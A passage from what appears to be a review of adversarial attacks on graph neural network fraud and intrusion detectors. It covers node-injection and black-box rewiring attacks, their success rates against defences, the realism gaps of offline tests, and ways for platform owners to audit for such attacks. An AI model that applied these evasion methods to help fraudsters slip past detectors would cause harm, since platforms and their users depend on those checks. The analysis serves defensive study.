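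Larger gangs succeeded more often. For gangs with more than 1,000 members and neighbours, CARE-GNN missed 98.7% of the fraud after the attack, compared with 58.7% for gangs with at most ten. Part of the difference comes from the budget, which grows with gang size up to a limit. A gang in the smallest group could add only one node.

The budgets are measured in nodes and edges, not money. A fake review costs little, but a fake insurance claim may need a policy, a diagnosis and a doctor willing to lie, and it exposes the gang to prosecution. An outside gang is also unlikely to see the insurer's claims graph, so the insurance experiment is a better model of an attack by a corrupt employee.

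A gang may also be unable to create some of the edges one at a time. In the news graph, two articles share an edge if several of the same users tweeted both. A gang could link a new article to ten others by having its accounts tweet all eleven, but this might also link the ten old articles to one another. MonTi's output doesn't include these extra edges.

### Attacking without scores or queries

Most live services reveal less than these attacks need. In *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume that the attacker sees only the predicted label and knows nothing of the model's architecture, gradients or scores. They adapted an existing edge attack so that it only injects nodes. However, they tested it on whole-graph classification, where the attacker submits a complete graph and reads one label. The results therefore don't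 show how it would perform against a single account in a shared network.

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) goes further and gives the attacker no feedback. It attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node, such as films, actors and directors. The attacker sees each target's direct links, its true label, and the features of its neighbours and of some possible new neighbours. The attacker trains a surrogate on this information, then uses projected gradient ascent to choose strict rewirings that push the target towards a wrong class. Each rewiring replaces a link with another of the same type, so a film that loses an actor gains a different actor.

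To avoid detection, the attack also penalises new neighbours that are less similar to the target than the ones they replace. The attacker trains a detector alongside the attack to recognise altered neighbourhoods, and the attack favours changes that this detector misses.

The table gives the share of correctly classified targets that three rewirings caused a model called HGT to mislabel.

| Attack and defence | ACM (papers) | DBLP (authors) | IMDB (films) |
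|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring, no defence | 32% | 41% | 39% |
| Blackknife, no defence | 84% | 69% | 63% |
| Blackknife, dissimilar new edges removed | 83% | 68% | 54% |
| Blackknife, altered neighbourhoods detected | 65% | 51% | 45% |

The attack did well without any queries, and the similarity filter hardly affected it on ACM and DBLP. But on IMDB a film has only about four links, to three actors and a director, so three rewirings are a large change. This helps explain why even random rewiring was effective there.

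The attacker also knows more than "one-hop access" suggests. Gao and colleagues chose 10% of the papers, authors or films as targets and trained one surrogate model on the links and true labels of all these targets. A fraudster knows which accounts are their own fakes, but rarely knows the true status of 10% of all accounts.

The changes are even harder to make. Nobody can remove an actor from the cast of a released film, and an author usually can't take their name off a published paper. Blackknife therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need queries, but not that the attacker could make the changes. Venturi and colleagues' intruder can easily add the edges but has no way to check whether the detector has missed the attack.

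### Conditions that a fixed dataset leaves out

None of these experiments attacked a running service. They differ in how close their data come to one:

| Study | Data | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Real news, reviews and insurance claims, offline | Whole graph and some labels |
| Venturi and colleagues | Recorded network traffic, offline | Compromised machines and some addresses |
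| Zhao and colleagues | Public network-traffic datasets, offline | No knowledge of how the owner builds the graph |
| Lei and colleagues | Citation benchmarks | Whole graph and all labels except the test set |
| Ma and colleagues (GraphTextack) | Citation, Wikipedia and product benchmarks | Graph and confidence scores |
| Gao and colleagues | Paper, author and film benchmarks | Targets' links and labels, plus some features |
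| Zhou and colleagues | Whole-graph benchmarks | Predicted labels |

Using real data makes the graph and the fraud more realistic, but it doesn't show whether an attack lasts, because a live graph keeps changing after the attacker has finished. In the fake-account example, the spammer's account has 20 neighbours. Adding three new accounts that each score −3.5 flips its label, but leaves its total score at only −0.3. If one ordinary user scoring 0.5 then becomes a friend, the total rises to 0.2 and the platform labels the account "fake" again. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't show this effect, because it applies each target's changes to the original graph, reads the label, and undoes the changes before moving to the next target.

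Retraining is the only one of these conditions with much evidence. The earlier comparisons by Ngo and colleagues and by Peng and Xu show that its effect depends on the attack. Poisoning tests, including GraphTextack's, usually retrain the model once on a graph changed only by the attack. A platform that retrains every month also collects new labels and users, which could weaken an attack or, if nobody corrects the wrong labels, reinforce it.

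Account removal could matter more. Suppose the platform has a 10% chance of removing each fake account on any given day. The chance that all three accounts survive seven days is 0.9²¹, or about 11%. Losing one account raises the spammer's total score to 3.2 and changes the label back. The attacker could create spare accounts, but each one increases the risk that the platform finds the whole group. In their main experiments, neither Choi and colleagues nor Lei and colleagues remove injected nodes after the attack.

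They also don't model users refusing friend requests. If new profiles can't score below −1.6, the spammer in the example needs four existing users to accept requests as well. If 30% of users accept, this takes about 13 requests on average. The platform can see the refusals, but they add no edges to the graph, so a budget that counts only new edges leaves them out. Venturi and colleagues' attack doesn't face refusals because network connections don't need consent, so their results are weak evidence about attacks that rely on friendships.

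An owner can measure most of these effects without risking the live system. They could copy last month's graph, insert the attack on the first day, and replay the real additions and deletions with the usual daily scoring and scheduled retraining. Removing fake accounts at the moderators' usual rate would show how many labels are still wrong after a week. It is harder to simulate whether users would accept the fake accounts' requests, but past acceptance rates for requests from new accounts would give a reasonable estimate.

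### Low risk or little disclosure

Offline experiments can't show whether anyone has used these attacks against a production system. If public evidence from such systems is thin, one explanation is that the attacks are rarely worth the effort. The attacker needs data about other people's nodes, has to produce believable content, and may get little feedback. A blocked spammer can open another account instead, and a fraudster can befriend genuine users without running an optimisation. Attacks that succeed on benchmarks also may not work on deployed systems, since Bahi judges that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

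The other explanation is that the attacks happen but stay hidden. A successful attack produces a "genuine" label, which gives the owner no reason to investigate. Even if the owner later discovers the fraud, nothing may distinguish links chosen by an algorithm from ordinary camouflage. Companies also have reasons to keep such cases private, since publicity could embarrass them and help other attackers. The insurer that supplied Choi and colleagues' data stayed anonymous.

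The low-risk explanation seems more likely for attacks that need the whole graph or thousands of queries, but it is much less convincing for network intrusion, where the attacker already controls machines and can easily add edges. Owners can test which explanation fits their own system without relying on public reports. They can take accounts that the model labelled genuine but investigators later confirmed as fake, remove the links added shortly before the model's label changed, and rerun the old model. If the label often returns to "fake", and removing recent links from genuine accounts rarely has the same effect, someone is probably already benefiting from this weakness, whether or not they used an algorithm to plan it.
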